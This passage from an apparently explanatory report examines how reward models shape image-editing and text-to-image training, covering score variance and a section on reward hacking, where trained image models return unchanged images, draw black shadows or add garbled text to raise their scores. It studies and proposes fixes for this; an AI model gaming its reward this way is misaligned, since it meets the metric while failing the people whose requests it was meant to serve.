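|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labelling model (%) | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Accuracy of the reward model (%) | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Standard deviation of the reward model's scores | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| Trained editor, graded by GPT-4.1 | 6.38 | 6.29 |
| Trained editor, graded by GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.77 |

GPT-5 labelled edits more accurately than GPT-4.1, and the reward models trained on their labels were equally accurate, yet GPT-4.1's labels led to the better editor. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores. The scores from the reward model trained on them also varied more, and the larger differences between edits' scores gave the editor a stronger training signal.

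*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a theoretical study of language models by Noam Razin and colleagues, proves that training can be extremely slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a model tends to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can then give better results in the same training time.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model picks output $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and training adjusts a separate parameter $\theta_i$ for each output, with $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The average reward is $J = \sum_i \pi_i r_i = \bar r$, and its slope with respect to each parameter is

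$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Since no probability exceeds 1, the overall size of the slope has a limit:

$$\|\nabla J\|^2 = \sum_i \pi_i^2 (r_i-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i (r_i-\bar r)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(r).$$

If the variance of a reward model's scores is tiny, each training step changes the model being trained very little. For example, one reward model might score four edits, from best to worst, as 2.03, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00, for a pairwise accuracy of 100%. Another might score them 4, 2, 3 and 1, getting one of the six pairs wrong for an accuracy of 83%. But the second model's scores are spread a hundred times as widely, so training with it at first moves much faster in a mostly correct direction.

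This argument doesn't carry over directly to EditScore, because Luo and colleagues used a form of GRPO, which rescales each group's scores and so cancels any change in their overall spread. A wider spread could still help by producing fewer ties, or by making real differences larger relative to the random variation between runs. But if a reward model's scores vary mainly because some requests are easier than others, that variation doesn't help in choosing among edits for the same request.

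The evidence is thin. The two editors differ by 0.08 points when GPT-4.1 grades them and 0.07 when GPT-5 does, while the interval that Luo and colleagues report for another comparison on the same benchmark extends 0.17 points either side. Both graders scored the same edits, so their agreement doesn't show that a second training run would give the same result. The theory gives a good reason to measure how much scores vary within a group of edits, but this experiment doesn't establish that this variance, rather than chance, explains the difference between the editors.

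### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an image model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as reward scores rising while people judge the images worse.

Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case in image editing. They first trained the editor with a reward that averaged FIRM-Edit-8B's scores for execution ($E$) and consistency ($C$). Consistency was much easier to improve, so the editor learned to return the source image almost unchanged.

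If both scores run from 0 to 1, an unchanged image has $E=0$ and $C=1$, so its average is 0.5. An honest but mediocre edit with $E=0.5$ and $C=0.5$ gets the same reward. The remedy was to multiply the scores instead of adding them:

$$R = E\,(0.6 + 0.4\,C).$$

The unchanged image now gets 0 and the mediocre edit gets 0.4. An edit still gets a bonus for consistency, but only if it does at least part of what the user asked. The table gives the results on GEdit-Bench.

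| Reward formula | Instruction following | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| $0.5E + 0.5C$ | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| $0.6E + 0.4C$ | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| $E(0.6 + 0.4C)$ | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The useless editor in the second row scored highest for visual quality, presumably because untouched source images have no editing faults. All three training runs used the same reward model, with the same benchmark score, but their overall results ranged from 1.06 to 7.84, a difference that no benchmark of the reward model alone could have predicted.

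Text-to-image training led to a different kind of reward hacking. When the reward measured only instruction following, the image model generated a black shadow of the object for short prompts that gave just an object's name. Zhao and colleagues again fixed this with a multiplicative reward, $I(0.4 + 0.6\,Q)$, where $I$ is instruction following and $Q$ is image quality.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small image model Janus-Pro-1B with several rewards and tracked eight measures during training. Training with HPS, a reward for human preference, made the images vivid and oversaturated, and they matched their prompts less well. When the reward was an object detector, the model drew simple scenes around the requested objects, and the measures of attractiveness fell. Combining the two rewards only partly reduced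 these problems.

Every reward led to structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues therefore prompted a general model to look for such faults and added this reward, ArtifactReward, to the others. On the WISE test, adding it to HPS raised the realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

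The same test is a reason to be cautious about automatic evaluation. Training with HPS alone raised the automatic grader's realism score from 0.36 to 0.45, even though Hong and colleagues found the resulting images unrealistic. Either the untrained model's images were even less realistic, or the grader missed many of the faults.

Ban and colleagues found that an image model trained on preference alone could add garbled text that nobody had requested, or make pictures too photographic when the prompt called for a cartoon. They use a general model to detect these known tricks. When it finds one, it cancels any positive preference reward for that image:

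$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0),$$

where $z$ is the preference reward relative to the other images in the batch, and $v$ is 1 if the detector finds a trick and 0 otherwise. A flagged image with a reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with −0.5 stays where it is. Avoiding a trick earns nothing extra, so the image model has no reason to produce whatever pleases the detector. The weakness is that researchers must notice a trick before they can write a check for it.

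### Why a fixed set of pairs can miss reward hacking

A benchmark can reveal that a reward model overrates black shadows or garbled text only if the benchmark includes pictures with those flaws. Image models may never make such pictures until they are trained with the reward model.

Best-of-N selection is less exposed to this problem. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, a reward model with 75% accuracy has errors that vary as much as quality does, so about half of the apparent gain from choosing the highest-scoring image is real and the rest is error. Best-of-N selection can also choose only among images that the image model already makes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a very rare kind of image common.

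Pairwise accuracy also gives little weight to rare errors. Suppose one benchmark pair in 200 has an image with garbled text, and the reward model gets all of these pairs wrong. Fixing this would raise its accuracy by half a percentage point, which is well within sampling error. But an image model trained with this reward model could learn to put garbled text in most of its pictures.

Hong and colleagues tested for one such blind spot with 202 pairs of images, each pairing an image that people had marked as free of structural faults with one that had them. HPS scored the fault-free image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than guessing. HPSv2, from the same family, had matched 83.3% of the labels in its own test set. ImageReward did best among the existing reward models, at 68% with half credit for ties, although it had done slightly worse than HPSv2 on MMRB2. ArtifactReward reached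 80%.

A set like this covers only the faults its makers thought to include. To find new ones, researchers would need to keep collecting human labels on images from the model in training, and compare those images with ones from before training began. Stopping training early can limit the damage, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that this does not remove the causes. It also requires knowing when quality has begun to fall, which the reward model's scores cannot show.
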